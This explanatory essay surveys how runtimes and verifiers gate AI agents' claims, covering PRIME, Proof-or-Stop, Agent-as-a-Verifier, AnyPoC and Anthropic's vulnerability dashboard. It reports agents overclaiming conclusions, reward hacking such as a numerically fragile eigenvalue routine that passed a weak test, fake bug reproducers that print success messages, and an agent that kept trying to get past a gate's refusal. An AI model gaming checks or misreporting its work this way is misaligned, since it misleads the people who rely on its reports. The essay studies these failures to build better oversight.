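In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) built a gate for agents that check records against an organization's requirements. Their main example is a hypothetical company deciding whether a vulnerability report is ready for investigation. The report needs a description and either a link to a published security advisory or both a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed.

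If an agent finds that no curator has reviewed the advisory, it might still accept the report, although its checks don't justify that. It might also settle for a weaker conclusion, such as "the report has a description", without looking for the link. PRIME tries to prevent both mistakes.

Before any checking starts, a person or a model writes down every combination of conditions that would justify each conclusion. Khosravi and Huo call such a combination an *evidence route*. Acceptance has two:

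- Route 1: description, severity rating, curator review
- Route 2: description, reference to a published advisory, URL

The *runtime*, a program separate from the agent, confirms that the routes are in a valid format and stores a hash of them before allowing the first check, so nobody can drop the curator review from route 1 after learning that the review is missing.

The agent chooses which checks to request, but the runtime carries them out and records each result in a ledger. Every condition starts as unknown and becomes true or false once the runtime has checked it. In the example, the ledger might develop like this:

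| Condition | At the start | After three checks | After five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Unknown | True | True |
| Severity rating | Unknown | True | True |
| Curator review | Unknown | False | False |
| Advisory reference | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| URL | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| Strongest conclusion allowed | None | The report has a description | The report is ready for investigation |

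The last row follows from PRIME's authorization rule. If z is the ledger, the runtime allows

Auth(z) = all conclusions c for which some route to c, or to a stronger conclusion, is complete in z.

A route is complete only when the ledger records every condition on it as met, so an unknown condition blocks a route just as a false one does. After the third check, route 1 can no longer succeed and route 2 still has two unknown conditions. If the agent now asks to accept the report, the runtime rejects the request.

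The runtime also gives the agent its next step. It finds the strongest conclusion the agent could still reach with its remaining checks, then the route to it that needs the fewest checks. Here it directs the agent to the advisory reference and the URL. If the agent tries to report the weaker conclusion instead, the runtime holds the request. If the agent tries to stop, the runtime sends a reminder, up to three times. In an optional last step, called *completion*, the runtime runs the remaining checks itself when the agent finally stops.

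The runtime then writes the answer from fixed templates and lists the supporting checks. The agent therefore can't add a stronger claim in its own words, and anyone with the routes and the ledger can confirm the answer without trusting the agent.

The order of the checks matters when the budget is small. Route 2 alone needs three checks, but an agent that tries route 1 first has used three by the time the curator check fails. With a budget of three or four, it would have to stop at the weaker conclusion. Five checks are always enough in this example because they cover every condition on both routes. Khosravi and Huo prove more generally that if the rules are correct, the checks are exact and the runtime can locate the evidence, completion reaches the strongest justified conclusion once the budget covers all the relevant checks.

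### Authorization is not truth

An authorized conclusion can still be false. The curator's record may be out of date, or the company may have forgotten to require something important. For the probability that a user sees an unjustified conclusion, Khosravi and Huo prove the bound

P(unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(wrong rules) + P(wrong observation) + P(gate failure) + P(wording failure).

A gate failure would let through a conclusion that the ledger doesn't authorize, and a wording failure would make the answer stronger than the conclusion. Neither can happen if the runtime and its templates work as designed, whatever the agent does. Users have to trust the runtime to work correctly, as they do the checker in proof-carrying code.

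The other two terms remain. If a review relies on five observations, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the second term can be as high as 5%. The bound is still useful because it shows where to look for errors. An organization can test its rules against cases with known correct outcomes and test the observations separately.

Khosravi and Huo measured the effect of wrong observations on 240 tasks in which a language model had to judge a text, for example by deciding whether a clinical trial admits only adults. The agent had to attach a verbatim quotation to each judgment, but about 10% of the judgments that the runtime accepted were wrong. PRIME reported an unjustified conclusion on 4.6% of the tasks, compared with 1.7% without guidance, because the guidance prompted the agent to make more judgments, and so more wrong ones.

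The test of wrong rules used the US regulation on publishing clinical trial results. A language model read the regulation and wrote routes for three conclusions: that a trial must report results, that the results are due, and that the sponsor submitted them late. A script then applied these routes to 1,999 registered trials. Judged against an independent tracker of the same registry, 70 of the script's conclusions (3.5%) were too strong. Of these, 55 involved trials whose sponsors had filed a certification, which can extend the deadline. The model had left this extension out of the rules.

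On a sample of 600 of these trials, the agent under PRIME overstated 0.3% of its conclusions without completion and 3.2% with it. Completion reliably pursues the strongest conclusion the rules authorize, so it also reaches any mistake in those rules. The agent on its own often stopped at the weakest conclusion, which happened to avoid the faulty part of the rules.

### The test on 480 tasks

Khosravi and Huo compared instructions with enforcement on 480 tasks they built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task has three conclusions of increasing strength. An agent scores 33.3, 66.7 or 100, depending on the strongest conclusion it reports that the record supports, and zero if it reports none. The highest possible average is 59.2 because many records don't support the strongest conclusion.

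| Setup | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with tools only | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent told to verify its answer | 19.9% | 10.0 |
| Agent also shown the routes and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusal alone | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, refusal and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, refusal, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Telling the agent to verify its answer did not help. Showing it the requirements made its answers more useful but no more reliable, partly because it then reported a conclusion on nearly every task, which gave it more chances to overclaim. On 67 tasks, the fully informed agent reported a conclusion even though the ledger it could see showed a failed check on every route.

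The zeros in the table follow from the test's design. PRIME enforced the same routes that were used for scoring, and the checks read the same values, so it could not have reported anything unjustified. It is more informative to look at how often the agent overclaimed without the gate and how much useful output was lost with it. Refusal alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent tended to stop at the first conclusion it was allowed to report.

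The 26.7% figure is also not an estimate of how often agents overclaim in practice. In 199 of the tasks, Khosravi and Huo set a requirement that the record could not meet. The task behind the vulnerability example requires a made-up value in the curator-review field, although a curator had reviewed that advisory. The main agent also used Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024. Two of the three other models they tried overclaimed on 18% to 19% of the tasks without the gate. The third, a smaller model, rarely reported any conclusion.

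Checking the answer afterward was less effective than guiding the agent during the review. Khosravi and Huo calculated that a filter that never makes a mistake and allows unlimited retries would score at most 43.5, because an agent that only rewrites its answer gathers no new evidence. When they had a language model judge the finished reviews, unjustified conclusions fell from 26.7% to 14.4% of tasks, but the score also fell, to 35.0.

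In this test, however, a short script with no language model also scored 59.2. A program that has the location of every piece of evidence can run all the checks. An agent becomes useful when it has to find the evidence first. In a version of the test with three possible locations for each value, PRIME's agent scored 51.5 on the smallest budget, compared with 40.3 for a script that tried the locations in order. With twice the budget, the script scored 58.5 and the agent 48.8, because the agent again stopped too early.

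### Proof-or-Stop

Software development has a similar problem, because a coding agent can call its own work "tested", "reviewed" or "ready to merge" at any time. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) treats these words as claims and lets the work move to the next stage only when a program has confirmed the evidence for the current one. The evidence must also apply to the present version of the code, so a passed test doesn't count if the agent has edited the code since.

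*Loop Engineering* (2026) adds that the evidence should come from a different system than the one that took the action. If a server accepts an agent's request to install a new version, this doesn't show that the new version is running. A gate should query the running service for its version.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of working on tasks with planted faults and counted how often each worsened a failure in which code passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with a simple loop, in 14 with an added reviewer, and in 2 when the work had to pass the review. The two methods with a reviewer used similar amounts of computation, so enforcing the review probably mattered more than having one. The problem was rare even in the simple loop, and the experiment covered only 24 tasks and one family of models.

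Khosravi and Huo also adapted Proof-or-Stop to their 480 tasks. Their version shows the agent which checks have failed or are missing, and the agent then has to run them. It reported no unjustified conclusions and scored 52.0, higher than PRIME without completion, but needed about 12 model calls per task instead of 5 or 6. These results are for the adapted version, not the original system, whose code Huang and colleagues had not published.

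### When the requirements have to be worked out

PRIME needs a list of conditions that a program can look up, and most tasks don't come with one. If someone asks an agent to write a faster mathematical routine, the checker first has to work out what a correct routine must do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, give this work to language models but leave the verdict to a fixed program. The models work in six separate roles:

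| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Splits the agent's work into claims and records which claims depend on others |
| Compiler | Lists what has to be true for each claim to hold |
| Critic | Looks for gaps and excessive demands in that list |
| Oracle | Proposes a way to check each item |
| Executor | Runs the check and saves the output |
| Judger | Reviews whether the check was adequate and the executor ran it faithfully |

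The order of the work and the limits on what each role sees are meant to prevent bias. The extractor finishes before any check runs, so the results can't influence which claims it picks out. The compiler lists the requirements for the finished work from the original task and a description of the starting files, without seeing the agent's actions, answer or delivered files. An agent therefore can't lower the standard by announcing that its goal was to pass the tests it was given.

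The critic tries to describe two kinds of counterexample to each list. In the first, every requirement is met although the claim is false, as with the sorting function that always returns an empty list. In the second, a requirement is broken although the claim is true. For example, if the requirements demanded a particular sorting method, they would reject a correct function that used another one. If the critic finds either kind, the compiler has to repair the list, and the claim stays unverified if an objection still stands after the last round.

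Each requirement also specifies whether the checker has to examine the delivered files or may rely on the record of the agent's tool calls. If the files are needed, a line in the record saying that a test passed can't settle the matter. The fixed program then combines the results into one of five verdicts on the finished work:

| Verdict | When the program awards it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check holds, with conclusive evidence |
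| Supported | Every check holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Some checks could not run in the saved environment, and the rest hold |
| Unverified | A check crashed, timed out or failed its review, or all the evidence comes from the agent's record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks a requirement |

A check that goes wrong counts neither as a pass nor against the work. Intermediate claims get the weakest verdict among the claims they depend on, but the finished work doesn't, because an agent can reason badly and still deliver a correct routine.

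The separation was less strict in the experiments than in the design. Sun and colleagues enforced the limits on each role's tools mainly through instructions, although a sandbox cut off network access for the roles that handled evidence. All six roles also used the same model.

### Choosing among five attempts

Sun and colleagues first used Agent-as-a-Verifier to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, where some attempts passed the official test and others failed. The researchers compared the system with the method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which has a model score the attempts in pairs and picks the one with the highest total. With the same model as judge, Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a passing attempt on 30 of the 36 tasks and the scoring method on 24. The scoring method's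 best published setup, which used a different model, reached about 28.

On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences decided the choice. But the rules for ties may have exaggerated the advantage of Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first had passed, and a method with only a few possible verdicts is more likely to produce ties than one with finely graded scores.

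Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the system while it was working. The agent submitted claims and got back counterexamples to the false ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passed by the agent alone | Passed with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (inputs that trigger known software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

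On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent then found the right one.

The verifier didn't help on every task. On Terminal-Bench, the agent passed 16 tasks only with it and 6 only without it. Sun and colleagues ran each task once per setup, so some of these differences are probably luck. The agent with the verifier also used far more computation, and the researchers did not test how much the agent alone would have improved with the same amount.

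### A solution that fooled the official test

One Terminal-Bench task is to write a routine that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix faster than a standard library does. Each eigenvalue λ of a matrix A has a corresponding vector v for which Av = λv, and the routine's answer must satisfy this equation within a small tolerance.

For a 2 × 2 matrix A with a and b in its top row, the submitted routine used v = (b, λ − a) as the eigenvector whenever b was not zero. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores only about 16 significant digits, so the difference between λ and a can be lost when they are almost equal. After testing 4,083 matrices, the executor found one in which a was about −5.4 × 10²³ and λ differed from it by less than 1. Numbers of that size are stored about 67 million apart, so the computer calculated λ − a as zero. The second entry of Av was then 0.53,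 while that of λv was 0. The standard library's routine handled the same matrix correctly.

The official test gave the solution full marks. It checked the equation on only one random matrix of each size from 2 to 10, all with entries of ordinary magnitude. It also timed the routine on 100 more matrices of each size but did not check those answers. Agent-as-a-Verifier marked the solution as refuted and saved the matrix that exposed the failure, so anyone can reproduce it.

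Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in a test instead of doing the task. The label is plausible because the agent submitted the routine even though the same equation had failed on a 2 × 2 matrix in its own later stress test. But the agent may have considered such extreme matrices irrelevant. Either way, the routine breaks a requirement stated in the task.

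### Checkers that repeat the agent's mistakes

Agent-as-a-Verifier chose wrongly on six of the 36 tasks. In two of them, it verified a failed attempt because the checker, though separate from the agent, relied on something the agent had produced. In one, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the checker compared the result with the database the agent had repaired. In the other, the checker took the agent's own ranking of documents as proof that the ranking was right.

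Separate models can also share mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a checker from a different model family often helped more than one from the same family, and compared especially well with a model checking itself.

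A checker that runs on a different model may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Kadaboina's *Pramana* cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding tasks. These findings are compatible, because models may seldom fail on the same item and still tend to give the same wrong answer when they do.

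A check by the same model can still help. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the checker can concentrate on one claim and may look up evidence that the agent never consulted. Khosravi and Huo tried this with their text judgments by asking the same model again in a fresh session that contained only the condition and the text. Unjustified conclusions fell from 4.6% to 0.8% of tasks. The second judgment stopped all 12 wrong judgments about clinical trials but only 7 of 13 about security advisories, where the model often repeated its mistake.

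An organization can measure this problem for its own agent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the important figure is the probability that the checker accepts the agent's work when it is wrong, because the checker's overall accuracy can hide this. If an agent is right in 90 of 100 cases, a checker that approves everything is also right in 90 of 100 cases, but it accepts all 10 errors.

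### Requirements that reject good work

A gate can be too strict as well as too lenient. In two more of its six failures, Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. One task named three code libraries that a video program could use, and the verifier rejected the program for also loading a basic module that comes with the programming language. Sun and colleagues had a stronger model judge some of the attempts again, and it corrected several errors, including the rejection of good work because no output displayed a version number. But it also rejected the video program and accepted the repaired database as evidence.

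Agents that write checkers as programs make similar mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a checker that rejected a harmless, permitted database query because the agent had left the query's tool off a list of approved tools. The agent had tested its checker, but never on a complete, valid solution. A team can avoid this by running every new checker on a few solutions known to be valid, preferably using different methods.

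Requirements can also be too strict. When Khosravi and Huo allowed only the strongest conclusion on each task, the agent still reported nothing unjustified, but its average score fell to 8.1. It reported a conclusion on fewer than 10% of the tasks where the records supported one. Most of the lost conclusions were weaker ones that the evidence justified, such as that a report has a description.

An agent may not find a permitted alternative after a refusal. In one task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the gate correctly blocked a forbidden action, but the agent kept trying to get past the refusal and failed the task in all five attempts.

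A gate may also become unreliable over time. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes a *stale* gate, which starts to reject good work because its reference data are old, from a *hollow* one, which still runs but no longer tests anything because the format of the work has changed. A hollow gate goes unnoticed because it doesn't prompt the complaints that a stale one soon does. A team can detect a hollow gate by regularly checking that it still rejects a saved set of faulty work.

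### The cost in computation

In Agent-as-a-Verifier, checking evidence took more work than producing it, although it usually takes less. Producing one of the recorded attempts cost about 2 cents and took 3 minutes, while certifying it took tens of minutes. The scoring method needed about five comparisons per task, each taking seconds. When the agent used the verifier during its work, each task took roughly ten times as long. Two of the six failures occurred because the decisive check could not run. One of those checks required an image-recognition model that the sandbox couldn't run.

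Much of this overhead comes from working out the requirements and checks anew for each attempt. PRIME reuses its routes for every record of the same kind, and looking up a field requires no model. Its agent made 5.5 model calls per task, compared with 4.4 for the fully informed agent without a gate. The second opinion on text judgments added 1.2 calls per task. It also blocked 46 correct judgments and 19 wrong ones, and the average score fell from 57.5 to 55.1.

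*VReAct* (2026) recommends running fixed checks on everything, because they take almost no compute and catch common faults such as empty, malformed or repeated output. Model judges are then needed only for answers that may look correct but lack support, for instance when the evidence is about a different person with a similar name. For the vulnerability report, a program can instantly confirm that the advisory link exists, and a model has to read the advisory only if the company also wants to know whether it describes the same flaw.

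## What the requirement removes and what it loses

A gate keeps out false candidates, but it also rejects some true ones. Three numbers determine how good its output is. The *base rate* p is the share of candidates that are true before any check, s is the share of true candidates that pass, and f is the share of false candidates that pass. *Precision*, the share of reported findings that are true, is then

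precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are true, and the gate passes 80% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones:

| | Candidates | Pass | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| False | 950 | 19 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 941 |

Of the 59 findings that pass the gate, 40 are true, a precision of 68%. The other 19 are false even though the gate stops 98% of false candidates, because false candidates outnumbered true ones by 19 to 1. The gate also loses 10 true flaws.

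If agents learn to satisfy the check and f rises to 10%, 95 false candidates pass and precision falls to 40/135, or 30%. Retries alone can raise f this much. If a false candidate has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Retries also let more true candidates pass, but even if all 50 did, precision would be only about 35%.

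A base rate of 5% is realistic for a broad search. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to build a reproducer for every reported bug. From about 2,700 reports that a language model had written about 12 large programs, the system produced 121 new bugs, or 4.5% of the reports. The true share of real bugs may be somewhat higher, since the system probably missed some.

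Because precision depends on the base rate, a figure from one set of candidates may not apply to another. *SmartPoC* (2025) checks reported flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Experts agreed with more than 98% of its confirmations on two collections, one drawn from expert audit reports. Suppose 90% of the candidates in such a collection are real and a gate has 98.65% precision there. With the same s and f, its precision would fall to about 30% if only 5% of the candidates were real.

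### Reproducers that reproduce nothing

Zhao and colleagues also measured s and f directly. They collected 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven programs, including Firefox, Chromium and SQLite. Half of each group came from a language model and half from people. Each system had to write a reproducer or report that it could not, and the researchers then examined each one by hand. They counted a reproducer as invalid if, for example, it only imitated the program or crashed for an unrelated reason.

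The last column below applies the results to candidates with a 5% base rate. It counts a true report as passing even if its reproducer was invalid.

| System | True reports with a valid reproducer | True reports with an invalid one | False reports with a "reproducer" | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 of 96 | 51 of 96 | 92 of 96 | 5% |
| AnyPoC, same model | 62 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 14 of 96 | 20% |
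| Codex | 47 of 96 | 40 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 5% |
| AnyPoC, same model | 61 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 4 of 96 | 45% |

The two ordinary coding agents almost always claimed success. A gate that accepted their word would leave precision at about 5%, where it started.

AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. One compares the report with the source code and rejects claims that look wrong. Another builds a reproducer and saves its output. A checker then reruns the reproducer in a fresh workspace, without seeing the builder's reasoning. On average, the agent that read the code made 72% of the rejections of false reports, before the system had built anything. The agent that tried to build a reproducer made 21%, and the checker made 7%.

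AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports during its search for new bugs, which could inflate its results. But it did about as well on the other half, which people had submitted and the projects had rejected. The small sample is a bigger problem. If a gate accepts 4 of 96 false reports, the 95% confidence interval for its false-acceptance rate is about 1% to 10%. If 5% of reports are real, the better version's precision could be between about a quarter and three quarters.

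*PoC-Gym* (2026) shows how such reproducers pass. One was supposed to exploit a flaw in plexus-archiver, a Java library for unpacking archives, but the model wrote its own unpacking routine with the same flaw and attacked that. Another printed a success message whenever a certain test file existed, whether or not the attack had done anything. *SmartPoC* warns that a model may also redefine important functions in the program under test.

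Zhao and colleagues describe the ordinary agents as gaming the task, but an invalid reproducer doesn't show whether an agent exploited the check or made a mistake. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore uses *unearned pass* for any pass without the required work, and reserves *reward hacking* for cases with evidence of deliberate exploitation. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the task called for an existing one. The check was too weak to detect the error, and nothing suggested that the agent had meant to exploit this weakness.

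Both kinds of unearned pass raise f, but they need different remedies. A weak check needs another condition, such as requiring the name of the file. If the agent is deliberately exploiting the check, a team may also have to limit what the agent learns from each rejection. In one case of reward hacking, the agent used partial feedback from the checker to learn how to pass.

### What Anthropic's 94.2% covers

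The largest public record of this kind is Anthropic's dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it showed these counts:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
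| Patched | 629 |

The firms reproduce each issue they review and judge whether it is real, so the 94.2% precision applies only to those candidates and may not hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage, so some candidates may have little evidence behind them. Based on the counts alone, the overall share of real issues could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the unreviewed candidates were real, to 99%, if all of them were.

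The reviewed candidates were also not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings. As of May, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 candidates, or 90.8%. In response to those figures, Echo, a software supply chain security company, warned in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) that the firms may have received the best candidates.

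The later figures are mildly reassuring. If the November count includes the May one, the firms confirmed 4,283 of the next 4,476 candidates, or 96%. The reviewed share of all candidates grew from 8% to 17%, so quality did not fall as the firms reviewed a larger share. But new candidates kept arriving, some of them from other models, and the firms may again have received the best ones. If the firms reviewed a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates, Anthropic could estimate the share of unreviewed candidates that are real to within about 5 percentage points.

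"Confirmed" also includes bugs that someone else had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because the bugs fall outside the threats the project defends against or affect code that programs rarely reach. The firms can also make mistakes. Anthropic regards the number of patches as a more reliable measure, though it lags because patches take time.

The 3,225 direct reports make up 63% of all reports sent to maintainers. The dashboard carries a warning that they may contain false positives, and some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. If 80% of the direct reports were real, 645 false ones would have reached maintainers. Report totals were also lower in the November update than in the October one, because Anthropic had found many duplicates among its findings and had withdrawn others.

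Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined an earlier version of the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. That version listed 247 entries as withdrawn or duplicates and 202 as fixed, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt the confirmation rate, then 91.4%. The comparison is weak evidence against that rate, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn if it duplicates a known issue or if someone has edited its details, and many real flaws were still waiting for a patch. Garrity's better-supported point is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, so those findings were true but too late to be useful.

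### Schneier's question about false alarms

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie published *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its model Mythos. They argue that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's impressive examples are representative, because the company didn't disclose how often the model's unfiltered output wrongly flagged code. They also cite independent tests in which similar models found nearly every real bug but also invented plausible flaws in code that developers had already repaired.

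Anthropic has since published the confirmation rate for 6,376 candidates, which is much more information than was available to Schneier and Lie. But the rate covers only the candidates that reached the firms, so Schneier and Lie's question about the unfiltered output remains open.

Reports on curl come closer to an answer because curl's team has judged whole batches of them. In May, a Mythos scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), the team accepted one, judged one an ordinary bug, and considered the other three false positives because curl's documentation already described the behavior.

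A larger batch arrived on 5 November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for open-source projects that ask for scans. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The one report that was completely wrong proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

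Precision is 91% (41/45) if the claim is that something in the code needs fixing, but 11% if the claim is that the code has a vulnerability. The outside firms might also have confirmed many of the 36 ordinary bugs, since they count bugs outside a project's threat model. The result for curl may still be unusually low, because people have searched its code for years and the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

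### True findings that never pass

In the worked example, the gate loses 20% of the true candidates. AnyPoC lost more, producing no valid reproducer for 34 or 35 of the 96 true reports, depending on the model. It failed most often on bugs that people had reported, missing 24 or 22 of 48. It did better on true reports from the language model, perhaps because AnyPoC had helped to identify those bugs. Ulysses demonstrated only 10 of 25 known flaws, with public advisories to guide it.

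Only part of this loss comes from the requirement for a reproducer. The version of AnyPoC that ran on Codex rejected more reports after reading the code, without trying to reproduce the bugs. This saved money but also discarded more true reports.

Tests like these probably understate the loss for the hardest flaws. Researchers can only count a missed flaw if they already know it is real, and people often confirm that by reproducing it. Tests therefore rarely include flaws that nobody can reproduce.

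Some faults occur only with special hardware. Suppose a driver corrupts memory only when a particular network card sends two signals at almost the same moment. A checker without the card needs an emulator that reproduces its timing. Shakevsky and colleagues note that Antiproof can give wrong results when a test requires hardware emulation or a login run by another company.

Even ordinary software can take a long time to set up for testing. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers spent more than 600 hours building 62 test environments, almost 10 hours each. Checking over 2,900 generated proofs took another 121 hours, or about two and a half minutes each. A team that can't spend 10 hours building an environment may reject a true finding whose proof would take minutes to check.

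Other faults appear only after a series of valid steps. A program might mishandle a peer that joins, changes its address, leaves and joins again while an old request is still open. If a peer can send 10 kinds of message, there are a million possible sequences of 6 messages, and a checker that tries 100 sequences a second can test them all in under three hours. For sequences of 10 messages, it would need more than three years. An agent that understands the code can skip most of these sequences, but it may skip the one that fails.

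A design weakness may not produce a failing run. Suppose a messaging system has no way to cancel a stolen key. The program meets its specification, so a checker would find no violation, but a reviewer can still see that one theft would expose every later message. The agent could demonstrate this by stealing a key in a test system, though a strict gate might reject the demonstration for assuming the theft.

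Some flaws are too dangerous to demonstrate on the real system, such as one in an infusion pump connected to a patient or one that would crash a controller running part of a power grid. A replica avoids the danger, but it may differ from the real system in a way that affects the result. Schneier and Lie expect models to be weakest on industrial controls, medical devices and older embedded systems, because their training data contain less of this software. Models may therefore find fewer candidates in these systems, and a strict gate would also reject more of the true ones. Models may also refuse to write an attack, which leaves a true candidate without a reproducer.

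### Does the rule favor what is easy to demonstrate?

These losses could also affect where agents look. Suppose an agent has 100 hours and can search either a program's message decoders or its procedure for recovering lost accounts. It finds a real flaw every 5 hours in the decoders and can demonstrate every one. It finds a real flaw every 10 hours in the recovery procedure but can demonstrate only one in ten.

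| Where the agent looks | Real flaws | Findings that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders | 20 | 20 |
| Account recovery | 10 | 1 |

If each flaw in account recovery does five times as much damage as a flaw in the decoders, the agent's time is better spent on account recovery. But an agent that developers reward for every finding that passes the evidence check will search the decoders, because more of its findings will pass there.

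Anthropic's published findings are consistent with such a bias. Of the 95 public CVE records on the November dashboard, 65 are classed as out-of-bounds reads or writes, or as use of memory after the program has released it. These errors are relatively easy to prove because sanitizers stop the program when one occurs. But they are also common in C and C++, the languages many of the projects are written in, so the list might look much the same without the proof requirement. To isolate the requirement's effect, someone would have to run the same agents on the same code with and without the requirement and compare what they examined.

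A team can reduce the bias by accepting more kinds of proof. AnyPoC found a fault in Firefox's JavaScript engine that caused no crash or wrong answer. The engine always used a slower method instead of its fast one to convert certain text to a number. The reproducer timed the faulty case at 165 milliseconds and a normal one at 5. A gate that accepted only crashes would have rejected this finding. But new kinds of proof take work. Shakevsky and colleagues expect that experts may have to write and review a new oracle for any flaw whose effects the existing ones can't detect.

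### Policies for claims without proof

The simplest policy is to discard unproven claims. Anthropic comes close to this in its bug bounty rules, which require a working proof of concept and let the company close theoretical reports written by AI. This suits a company that must pay to review every false report, but the people later harmed by a flaw it never examined have no say in the rule.

*Exploit-or-Disprove*, a draft blog post, proposes labels instead. When one agent rates a finding as high or critical, a second agent tries to write an exploit. If it fails, the finding stays in the report but is marked "unproven" and its severity drops to medium or low. In the post's example, removing duplicates left 16 of an audit's 24 raw findings. Eight of those went to the second agent, which proved four, downgraded three and rejected one. The other eight had lower ratings and entered the report untested.

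The label is useful, but lowering the severity confuses how bad a flaw would be with how likely it is to exist. An agent's failure to prove that anyone can open a hospital's medicine cabinet doesn't reduce the possible harm. A report should state the severity and the strength of the evidence separately. This policy also lets the first agent avoid the test by rating a doubtful finding as medium.

A label should also include the reason the proof is missing. In the worked example, the 941 rejected candidates include 10 true ones, so a candidate that failed the test has about a 1% chance of being real. If the test could not run because the hardware was unavailable, the chance is still 5%. AnyPoC discards a report with the same rejection whether the report is wrong or a reproducer is impossible to build, so readers can't tell which claims deserve another look.

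Agents can often prove a weaker claim than the one they wanted to make. If a decoder crashes only when a test calls it directly, the agent can report that fault without claiming that an attacker can reach it. The reports of 36 ordinary bugs in the curl batch would have been accurate if they had not described the bugs as vulnerabilities. But the gate has to give the agent some help, because an agent that receives only refusals, as in one of Khosravi and Huo's tests, tends to settle for the first conclusion it can get.

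A person still needs to review some unproven claims. At two hours each, reviewing all 941 rejected candidates would take 1,882 hours, or 188 hours for each of the 10 true ones. Reviewing the 59 that passed takes about 3 hours per true one. Reviewing the claims that the gate could not test would take 40 hours per true one if 5% of them are real, so a person should start with those, especially the ones that would do the most damage if true.

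The agent's own severity rating is a poor way to choose which unproven claims to investigate. Help Net Security reports that Mythos rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, and only one of those ratings survived review by independent scorers and the affected maintainers. One flaw in Temporal Server, a program that manages long-running tasks, went from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A reviewer can ask what access an attack requires before spending two hours on an unproven claim, since the answer may show that the flaw would matter little even if real.

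## What evidence does for the people who review

When a report comes without evidence, a reviewer often has to rediscover the flaw before judging it. Evidence lets the reviewer rerun the agent's test and concentrate on whatever looks doubtful. Here is how the decoder example might look as a finding ready for review, with invented details:

| Claim | Evidence | Reviewer's check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
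| A message with a count of 10 and 9 entries stops the program | Script, output of three runs, and a control with the count corrected to 9 | Run the script on a clean build (2 minutes) | Confirmed |
| Any peer can send the message | The script uses only a network connection and default settings | Read the 12 lines that connect and send | Confirmed |
| The cause is a missing comparison | The same script, run after a one-line change | Read the change and rerun | Confirmed |
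| Severity is high | The program stayed down for an hour in the test | Repeat with the standard installation | Disputed: it restarts after 20 seconds |
| The fault is new | Search of the list of known issues | Repeat the search | Not yet checked |

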